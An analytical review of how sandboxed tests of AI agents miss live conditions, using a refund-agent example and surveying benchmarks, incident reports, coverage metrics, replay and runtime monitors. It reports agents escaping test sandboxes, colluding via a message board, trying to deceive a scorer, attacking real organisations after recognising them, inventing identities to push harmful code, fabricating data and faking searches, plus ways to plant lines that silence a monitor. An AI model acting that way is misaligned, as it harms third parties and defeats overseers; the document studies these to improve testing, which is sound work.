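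A cleaner experiment would keep the task, records and tools the same and change only a clue that the agent is being tested, for example by replacing obviously invented names with realistic ones. Even that changes the text the model reads, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that a neutral rewording can affect tool use. The researchers would therefore need a comparison group with equally large changes that give no hint of a test.

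Comparing runs in which the agent mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't is less reliable. Agents may mention this more often in strange or difficult tasks, where they would behave differently anyway. An agent can also recognise a test without saying so.

Null results are also hard to interpret. If changing the clue makes no measurable difference, the agent may have missed the clue, or it may have noticed it and carried on as before. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a difference. Researchers would need about 2,300 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in double refunds from 1% to 2%.

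In the refund example's terms, "this is a test" is an unmodelled variable that is true in every sandbox run and false in the shop.

### When one test can stand for many

Whether one case can represent a whole class, as the uniformity hypothesis assumes, depends on what varies within the class. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *StressWeb*, compared several kinds of variation on the same tasks. They built ten websites with 149 tasks and ran eight models on each task in seven conditions. Their scripts checked intermediate steps as well as the final result. The averages across the eight models are:

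| Condition | Checks passed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged website | 53.9% | |
| Extra or disguised page code | 49.9% | −4.0 points |
| Actions that randomly fail | 46.2% | −7.7 points |
| Distorted page layout | 45.8% | −8.1 points |
| Pop-up windows | 43.0% | −10.9 points |
| Some buttons need a double click, with a notice | 31.3% | −22.6 points |
| Some buttons need a double click, without a notice | 26.2% | −27.7 points |

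Human participants completed every task in every condition, with only a few extra steps.

The order of the rows partly reflects how severe the researchers made each disturbance. For example, they set the chance of a failed action at 35%, and a higher setting would probably have done more harm. The double-click conditions also brought many agents close to the 100-step limit. Runs without a notice averaged 91 steps, compared with 62 on the unchanged website, so some agents may have run out of steps before finishing.

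The two double-click conditions allow a more direct comparison because they differ only in whether the page mentions the rule. The notice raised the average by about 5 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 10 points, while GLM-4.6V gained almost nothing. Most of the loss remained even when the agents could read the new rule.

The uniformity hypothesis holds only approximately for changes in wording, tool names, page layout or a customer's manner, although it should hold because the correct outcome stays the same. The average effect is often modest, but some agents fail almost completely after a change that a person would hardly notice, as AgentLM-14B did when tools were renamed. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a whole class of wordings or customers.

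A new click rule, a missing tool or a payment whose confirmation never arrives changes what the agent has to do, so such cases belong in separate classes. A tester could reasonably use five phrasings and a few kinds of customer to estimate how the refund agent handles requests about delivered parcels, but the case where a colleague issues a refund halfway through the conversation needs its own tests.

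## Agents on live systems

An agent on a live system can meet conditions that a test author didn't think of, such as a refund issued by a colleague. Researchers have measured agents on real websites. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI each disclosed that agents in their security tests had acted on real systems outside the test.

### Benchmarks on real websites

Recorded copies of websites go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 benchmark of recorded pages, and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated reference solutions. The paper introduced a successor, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites.

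OpenAI's Operator, the best of six agents tested, completed 61% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web. Developers had claimed success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, an older benchmark. Both benchmarks use live websites, so the live setting can't explain the drop. WebVoyager's tasks were easier, and a simple agent that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51% of a sample of them, compared with 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's automatic grades also often differed from people's. Xue and colleagues left websites with strong bot protection out of Online-Mind2Web, so it doesn't test one of the main differences between live websites and sandboxes.

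*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists later results on the same benchmark for two other agent harnesses and 12 models. The best combination, the SeeAct harness with GPT-5, reached 42.3%. This is well below Operator's 61%, but the harnesses differed and the websites may have changed between the tests. Nobody can rerun the old agent on the old websites to measure how much each difference affected the scores.

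### ClawBench

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 tasks that change something on a live website, such as ordering food, booking a trip or applying for a job. A person first completed each task and identified the web request that would submit the order, booking or application. During the agent's run, a program let all earlier traffic reach the website but blocked that request and saved its contents. Another language model then compared the agent's run with the person's.

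Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, with 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1%. GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model solved, although the person who recorded the reference run had completed each of them, typically in under five minutes.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that success on established benchmarks doesn't carry over to live websites. But they compare scores on different tasks, and the live tasks may be harder. Zhu, Li and colleagues provide better evidence that the live setting matters, because they ran a matched comparison of live and stored pages. Their stored pages were also a cleaner collection, though, which may explain some of the difference.

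The recordings give some idea of how much of ClawBench's difficulty comes from the live setting. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and attributed some to more than one cause. The last column is a rough judgement of whether an ordinary sandbox could have exposed the problem.

| Cause | Failures | Visible in a sandbox? |
|---|---|---|
| The website blocked automated visitors | 8 | Only if the builder adds blocking |
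| The agent stopped before the final submission | 7 | Yes |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Partly |
| The agent chose the wrong product | 4 | Yes |
| The page kept changing and the agent went in circles | 3 | Only if the pages change in the same way |
| The agent invented information | 2 | Yes |

Sonnet 4.6 failed 102 tasks. If websites blocked it in the same share of all those failures, and it would otherwise have passed every blocked task, its score without the blocking would be about 54% instead of 33%. Even under this generous assumption, almost half the tasks would remain unsolved.

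GPT-5.4's score is even weaker evidence about live websites. In at least half of its runs, the model sent no web requests, so something other than a website's behaviour stopped it.

The eight scores add up to 215 passes, but the program intercepted a final request in only 111 of the 1,224 runs, so at least 104 runs passed without sending one. The grading rules allow this if the agent has completed every earlier step and something blocks it at a permitted stopping point. The grader was Sonnet 4.6, which was also the top-scoring model. It doesn't seem to have favoured its own runs, since human graders gave them a slightly higher pass rate of 34.6%.

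Some of the failures could easily happen to an agent working for a real customer. In one task, GLM-5 had to apply for a flat through the property website Zillow. The site required proof that the visitor was human. After several failed attempts, the agent moved to a different rental site, against its instructions, and never submitted an application. Most sandboxes don't model whether a website accepts its visitor as human. A person's reference run can't reveal this problem either, because websites nearly always accept a person as human.

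Sandboxed tests could cover other failures without adding a new variable. While ordering from DoorDash, Sonnet 4.6 said the contents of its cart were correct but sent an order request without the cart's identifier. A sandbox could represent an incomplete order, even if no test had exercised that state. In a task for the charity Make-A-Wish, the same model made up a phone number and the grader still passed the run. The instructions already contained the customer's real details, but the grader didn't check the run against them.

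Even this benchmark is limited, because nothing happens after the blocked request. A refund agent tested this way would never encounter a payment that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost. Zhang and colleagues also excluded tasks with several irreversible steps in a row, so the benchmark can't test for a double refund, where the second refund is a mistake only because the first went through.

### The Hugging Face incident

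In the security tests that went wrong in 2026, an agent tried to break into a practice system, usually to retrieve a hidden piece of text that proved it had got in. Testers switched off the filters that normally block such behaviour to find out what the model could do.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 such tasks. The sandboxes were supposed to have no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internal package service. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, agents exploited an unknown flaw in that service to reach the internet, then broke into production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

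OpenAI had treated the package service as a safe opening in the boundary and assumed that the agents were isolated from each other. But many of them used the service and could see traces of each other's activity there. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

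For each agent's task, the messages of the other agents were an unmodelled variable, like the colleague's edits in the refund example.

The design also did not account for the possibility that a task had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Impossible tasks may not fully explain this, because agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join in.

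One warning had come in May, when agents in training runs left notes for each other through the same service. Another came on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff linked suspicious traffic to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the service as a message board. The staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. After the service broke down on 4 July, OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and restricted access, but it still relied on the service as a boundary when it resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents found another way out within three days.

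The two investigations differ on what the agents wanted. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents had concluded from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would check how they obtained the hidden text. They spent days trying to deceive it, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI's version had no such check.

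### Three break-ins found by searching old records

OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations.

The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had misunderstood each other. The designers had considered internet access but believed it was closed, so they had made no provision for a run in which it was open.

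The tests also didn't account for whether an invented name already belonged to someone, which made this worse. That omission does no harm in a sealed sandbox, but here one fictional target company had the same name as a real website's domain, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. In another run, a model uploaded harmful software to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

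For much of these runs, the models mistook real systems for parts of the test. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually realised in all four of its runs that the company was real, but continued. Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic thinks newer models may be trending towards better behaviour, but cautions that the three cases were not a controlled comparison.

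### Open internet access at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. AISI gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

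No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, so the technical boundary held, but the assumption that agents would use the internet only to fetch tools was wrong. On the internet, outside people's replies influenced what the agent did next. No version of the simulated network included outside people or modeled how they would respond.

AISI hadn't told the agents to leave other people alone, because it had thought this unnecessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. The faulty prompt can't fully explain what happened, since agents acted similarly in runs with the correct instructions. AISI is still uncertain when, or to what extent, the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

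### From test agents to agents in use

All of these agents ran without the safeguards that developers add to public products, and AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around ExploitGym. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the harness and instructions that ChatGPT uses in production. OpenAI also ran its production review system on recordings from the incident and found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

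The reduction is good evidence that the harness matters as well as the model. It doesn't show how often customers' agents fail, because they face different tasks. A review system that detects an attack on a server may also fail to flag a second refund, since each refund looks normal by itself.

### Failures without a denominator

One well-documented case is enough to show that a condition occurs and can cause harm. A shop that learns of a double refund after a colleague's edit has reason to add that edit to its tests, even if such cases are rare. To estimate how rare they are, the shop also needs to know how many comparable conversations went without a problem.

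Anthropic's review is unusual because it includes the total number of runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But four of the six came from the scenario with the real company's name, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in any one scenario. The rate in that scenario would be 10% if Anthropic ran it 40 times, but 0.1% if Anthropic ran it 4,000 times.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs in AISI's total, out of 43 attempts (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol for one, out of 35. The other five models had none in 44 attempts. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and materials online that later agents found and used. According to Red Sky Alliance's *Mythos 5*, AISI describes its 19 actions as a count, not a rate.

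Lack of independence is an even bigger problem in the Hugging Face incident. If "tens of thousands" of agents means between 20,000 and 90,000, the 700 attackers were between 0.8% and 3.5% of them. But the agents recruited each other, and the number might have been close to zero if nobody had started the message board. For some purposes, the 700 are therefore better treated as a single event. METR also analysed only agents that had used the board, so there is no comparison group to show why most agents never did.

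For agents in ordinary use, outsiders usually see only the failures that someone noticed and then made public. The expected number of published cases is

published cases = N × p × d × r,

where N is the number of runs, p is the failure rate, d is the chance that someone notices a failure and r is the chance that a noticed failure becomes public. Suppose three double refunds have become public, people notice half of all double refunds, and one in ten of those becomes public. About 60 then occurred. If agents had handled 10,000 refunds, the failure rate would be 0.6%, but if they had handled 10 million, it would be 0.0006%. The three reports would look the same.

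The 2026 incidents suggest that d can be low even for serious failures. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April, but the company found it only in July, after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything. AISI discovered its incident when a general security monitor, rather than someone watching the test, flagged unusual traffic.

Publication is selective too, because the organisation responsible usually controls the records. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could investigate, which excluded the earlier events in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR states that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also acknowledges keeping in mind, while drafting and editing, that companies might stop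 inviting outside investigators, but it stands by its findings.

A shop can estimate how often its agent issues double refunds better than an outside observer can, because it can count its own conversations. It could draw 1,000 of them at random and compare each with the payment provider's records, which would show double refunds whether or not any customer had complained. If it found two, its estimated rate would be 0.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02% to 0.7%.

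## Methods for widening the coverage of agent tests

A shop that counts double refunds in its records learns of each one only after paying it. Researchers have proposed several ways to make tests before release cover more of the live system's variety. Other researchers want developers to write down what their tests assume, or to check each action while the agent works.

### Coverage scores

An aviation coverage report lists code that the tests never ran. An agent's decisions aren't written in code, so Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, measures the coverage of five other things. For the refund agent, the results might look like this (the figures are invented):

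| Measure | What the tests covered | Score | Source of the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 12 of 13 tools | 92% | The agent's tool list |
| Paths | 40 of an estimated 52 sequences of actions | 77% | An estimate from the test runs |
| States | 60 states, with 60 expected | 63% | A number the tester sets |
| Boundaries | 15 of 20 extreme argument values | 75% | The tools' parameter definitions |
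| Models | 1 of 2 language models | 50% | The team's list of models to support |

Nobody can list every possible path, so Bhardwaj estimates the total from the rare ones. If the runs contain d distinct paths, of which f₁ occurred once and f₂ occurred twice, the estimate is d + f₁²/(2f₂). In this example, 12 paths occurred once and six occurred twice, which gives 40 + 144/12 = 52. Finding a new path can lower the score. If one more path occurs once, the estimate rises to about 55 and the score falls from 77% to 74%.

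The state score is 1 − e^(−n/λ), where n is the number of distinct states reached and λ is the number the tester expects. A suite that reaches as many states as expected scores only 63%. If the tester counts just the 60 states in the refund schema, no suite can score above 63%.

The overall score, 70% here, is the geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product). Bhardwaj prefers it to an ordinary average because a zero on any one measure makes the overall score zero. But testing the second language model would raise the overall score to 80% without adding any new situations.

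None of the five denominators includes a colleague's edit. The path estimate allows for unseen paths, but it relies on sandbox runs, where a path that starts with a colleague's edit never occurs.

*AgentAssay* also includes a procedure that finds the lowest of the five scores and generates tests to raise it, whereas aviation testers start from the requirements. If no test calls a tool, that can still be a sign that a test is missing or that the agent doesn't need the tool, much as unexecuted code in aircraft software can point to a missing test or unneeded code.

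Bhardwaj's trials comprised 7,605 runs with five models and cost $227. The main results are about how cheaply a team can detect that a changed agent behaves differently. Using a compact summary of each run's behaviour detected such changes with 86% power in cases where pass/fail results detected none. This lets a team rerun its old tests more cheaply, but it doesn't add new situations to them.

### Language models as environments

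In ToolEmu, a system from 2023, a language model writes the tools' replies. A tester can describe a closed bank account in one sentence instead of adding a data field and writing code for it. The model can also vary the wording of replies, which a programmed tool rarely does.

The replies are useful only if they are consistent with one another. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well seven language models predict what a tool call does. Each model received the current records, the call and the tool's source code, and had to predict the reply and every change to the records. The researchers then ran the code and compared the results with the predictions.

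| Changes made by the call | Samples | Samples with every change right, range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 99–100% |
| 1–2 | 50 | 22–50% |
| 3–6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% |

Some models did better on updates with 7–12 changes than on those with 3–6, because many of the larger updates repeat one simple change. The best of the seven models got 42.3% of all 400 samples right, compared with 25% for a program that always answers "nothing changes".

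Many of the errors did not show in the reply. Four of the models still wrote exactly the right reply in 50% to 64% of the failures with three or more changes. An emulated payment tool could correctly answer "refund accepted" but fail to record the transaction, which is the same fault as the payment stub's.

The scoring was strict, since one wrong field counted as a failure and some fields contained clock times that no model could predict. The models also ran without their reasoning modes. But most emulators' task is harder, because they must infer the current records from the conversation. An invented tool, though, has no program to match, so a consistent reply is enough.

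An emulator, like the unreliable channel in a protocol model, can return something the agent didn't expect. However, an emulator generates only one plausible reply per run, while a model checker tries every reply the channel allows. If lost confirmations are rare in the emulator's training text, it may never simulate one unless the tester asks for it.

### Environments generated from task descriptions

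*ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the environment as a program, which avoids the random variation of emulated replies. Starting from sample tasks in two existing datasets, the model infers what kind of system the tasks belong to, then its state variables and rules, and then its tools. A further step turns this plan into code. One agent then calls the tools, and another judges whether the results obey the rules. The researchers discard environments that score too low.

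Suppose a sample task is "Refund order 1042 to my credit card." The model would probably infer a schema with orders, payment methods and a refund status. It might add a return deadline that isn't in the task, because its training data covers many shops, so its schema could be broader than one tester's. But nothing in the task suggests a colleague who edits the same order, or this particular shop's slow payment provider. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that the environments cover only the domains in the two datasets.

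The checking agent can't find such a gap, because it compares the program with the inferred rules and not with a real shop. Language models also generate the tasks, the initial records and the functions that grade the final state, all from the same plan. The Ariane 501 tests had a similar weakness, because they followed incomplete requirements. A shop could look for gaps by comparing a generated schema with the columns of its live database.

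Generating tests automatically widens coverage of hidden instructions. *ToolHazard* automatically finds free-text fields that one tool can write and another tool later reads, so testers don't have to choose where to plant an attack. The resulting benchmark has 28 environments, 512 tools and 87 tasks averaging about 16 steps. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded between 1% and 59% of the time, depending on which of six templates wrapped the hidden instruction. These templates are still much less general than the attacker protocol engineers assume, who can send any message at any time.

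### Replaying real conversations

Recorded conversations contain situations that no test author thought of. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses them to test unreleased models. The researchers cut each conversation after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next reply. Graders look for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers use the frequency of each kind to forecast how often it will occur after release. After the release, the same graders check real traffic.

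OpenAI drew many of its older tests from production traffic. One set consists of prompts that had caused misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues instead sampled uniformly and analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases.

Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time. In the categories that the older prompts also covered, that share was 92% for the new method and 54% for the old one. For GPT-5.4, however, many of the rates had hardly changed, and the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

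The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used the browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, the researchers tested GPT-5.4 on replays of its own conversations. The largest errors mostly remained, so they came from differences between the test and production software, not from outdated conversations. Without those differences, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. Using real conversations therefore doesn't correct errors caused by an inaccurate test environment.

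The method also makes tests harder for models to recognize. When Williams and colleagues had a model judge whether transcripts came from tests, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of transcripts from each type of traditional test and 5.4% of real transcripts. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real transcripts.

Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because the files and services they used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In tests of OpenAI's internal coding agents, a language model therefore simulated the tool results. It could consult the original run, past tool replies and read-only network services, and it could execute commands in a copy of the code from that time. A second model, shown pairs of real and simulated runs, mistook the simulated run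 for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra resources, the figure was 11.6%. Coding suits this approach because developers keep old versions of their code. A shop may not keep old versions of its order records, and it can't restore its payment provider to an earlier state.

Suppose a colleague issued a refund during a recorded conversation, and the old agent's second lookup returned "refunded". The recording contains the effect of the refund, even though no schema has a field for a colleague's edits. But a new language model can diverge from the recorded conversation as early as its first reply, and if it looks up the order at a different point, the simulator has to determine whether the refund has already happened. The Ariane investigators didn't have this problem when they fed the recorded flight path to the measuring unit's software,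 because the same software responds to the same signals in the same way.

A sample of past conversations will still miss most rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky-looking conversations more often and correcting the estimate for the oversampling. They warn that even this may not help when the agent gains a new ability. If the shop gives its agent a tool for store credit, the old conversations may contain nothing that leads the agent to misuse it.

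*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a way to find failures that appear only in the full range of real use, based on how users respond to them. This works better for failures that annoy users than for those that benefit them, since a customer who is mistakenly refunded twice may not complain.

Outside testers usually can't access such traffic. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, consider public conversations as a substitute. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The comparison covered only chat, not agents that use tools.

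### Writing down the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If a justification is inadequate, development should stop. They write about tests for dangerous abilities and name three assumptions for an existing model:

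- The testers have considered every way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task it stands for.
- The testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. They don't see how anyone could currently justify the second and third assumptions for a system that acts on its own, because the system might take a route no human would think of or deliberately do badly in the test.

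A declaration for the refund sandbox could be more modest:

| Assumption | How the shop could check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody else changes an order during a conversation | Compare the times of staff edits and conversations |
| The payment provider confirms or rejects every refund at once | Measure the delays in the provider's records |
| The agent's instructions contain the current refund policy | Compare the dates of the two texts |

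This is the agent's equivalent of an aircraft's operating domain. The shop can check the first row only if its database records the time of every edit. Where it can check, the results also help it estimate the share of real cases that fall outside the schema.

A list of assumptions includes only those that someone thought of. Anthropic's testers believed that their models had no internet access, and they could have found out that this was false by trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox. They would have been less likely to list the assumption that no real company had the name they had invented. Someone also has to check each listed assumption against data, which apparently nobody did for Ariane's three unprotected variables.

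More recent publications recommend similar disclosures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls an agent's benchmark result incomplete without evidence of how well the simulation matches reality. It also cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on self-replication or evading human oversight. A published list of threats would make this kind of gap visible.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to follow "standardised protocols and tools" but specifies little about what an evaluation should contain. It is unclear from that wording whether a developer has to state what a test environment leaves out.

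### Checking each action as it happens

A runtime monitor compares an agent's actions with written rules while the agent works, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests such rules on recorded runs from AgentDojo and on the 483 attacks in STAC, each of which combines steps that look harmless individually.

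They wrote five general rules, covering the destruction of data, the removal of protections, payments, the sending of data to others, and changes to devices or settings. In logical notation, the first is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a)),

which means that whenever the agent takes a destructive action a, someone must have approved a earlier.

The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's 123 harmless runs, a small enough sample that the true rate could be anywhere from 22% to 38%. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the last harmful call, and in another 17.7% it came at that call.

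AgentDojo's users write only one message, at the start, so they never approve a proposed action. The rules therefore flagged every action of a risky type, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done the same. The rules would have approvals to check in the original τ-bench, where the policy tells agents to ask first. In 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations there, the customer gives permission before the agent changes anything.

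A more specific rule flags a payment only if its recipient hasn't appeared in earlier account data. On the banking tasks, this reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, but also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could defeat the rule by planting one line that looked like an account record, which stopped the alarm in 94% of the runs the rule had flagged. A revised rule counted a recipient as known only if the name came back in response to a lookup the agent had made. This blocked all the planted lines without changing detection. The revised rule fails if the attacker controls the tool that the agent consults.

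A monitor can use only what the system logs. Neither AgentDojo nor STAC records clock times or the state before and after each action. Kekatos and colleagues propose logging twelve fields for every event, including the time, the actor, the approval and both states. For the refund agent, the monitor could use the two states to detect a colleague's edit, even if no one had foreseen it. If the order just before the payment differs from what the agent last read, the monitor can stop the payment. The monitor would still miss a complaint in another channel, because the complaint isn't in the order record.

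As in aviation, the monitor needs a simple backup, and passing the case to a person is a reasonable one. The assumption that blocking one action ends the danger applies less well to agents, since those in the τ-bench safeguard study looked for other unsafe routes. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recordings, so their agents couldn't react to an alarm. Dantas and colleagues report that monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents, but conclude that the guarantees from such methods cover only single steps or short sequences.

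### The dispute over formal world models

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in very capable AI systems. They propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate those effects. The specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a limit on the probability of failure, that holds within the world model.

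Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests because relying on any test result means assuming that real inputs resemble the tested ones. Inputs change over time, and a deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only during it. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, compared with fewer than 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Better materials and inspections may also have contributed to the drop.

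Bhardwaj considers it infeasible to model a language-driven agent's states explicitly, because natural language makes the number of states effectively infinite. Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone can model the real world precisely, and their doubt applies here too. Dantas and colleagues found no method for language-driven agents that was sound, complete and scalable while also capturing the intended meaning and leaving the agent useful.

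Bhardwaj's objection applies to listing states, but an over-approximation that lets the agent call any tool at any time doesn't need such a list. However, the more behaviour a world model allows, the fewer useful rules anyone can prove.

Much therefore depends on whether engineers can limit effects they haven't identified. Bridge builders often can, because wind, traffic and snow all act on a bridge as forces, and one safety margin covers them all. Similarly, a payment tool that refuses second refunds protects the shop from them whatever the cause. The world model then needs to include only the assumption that every refund goes through this tool, and the guarantee fails only if someone pays a refund another way, such as by manual bank transfer.

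A rule like "the agent never harms a customer" has no such single point of control. The world model would have to describe how refunds, delays and wrong advice affect different people, and the specification would have to define harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm and causation are hard to define formally in general, though they point to existing proposals. The proof would not cover any effect missing from the world model, and in the case of WPA2 it took 12 years for someone to find such an omission.
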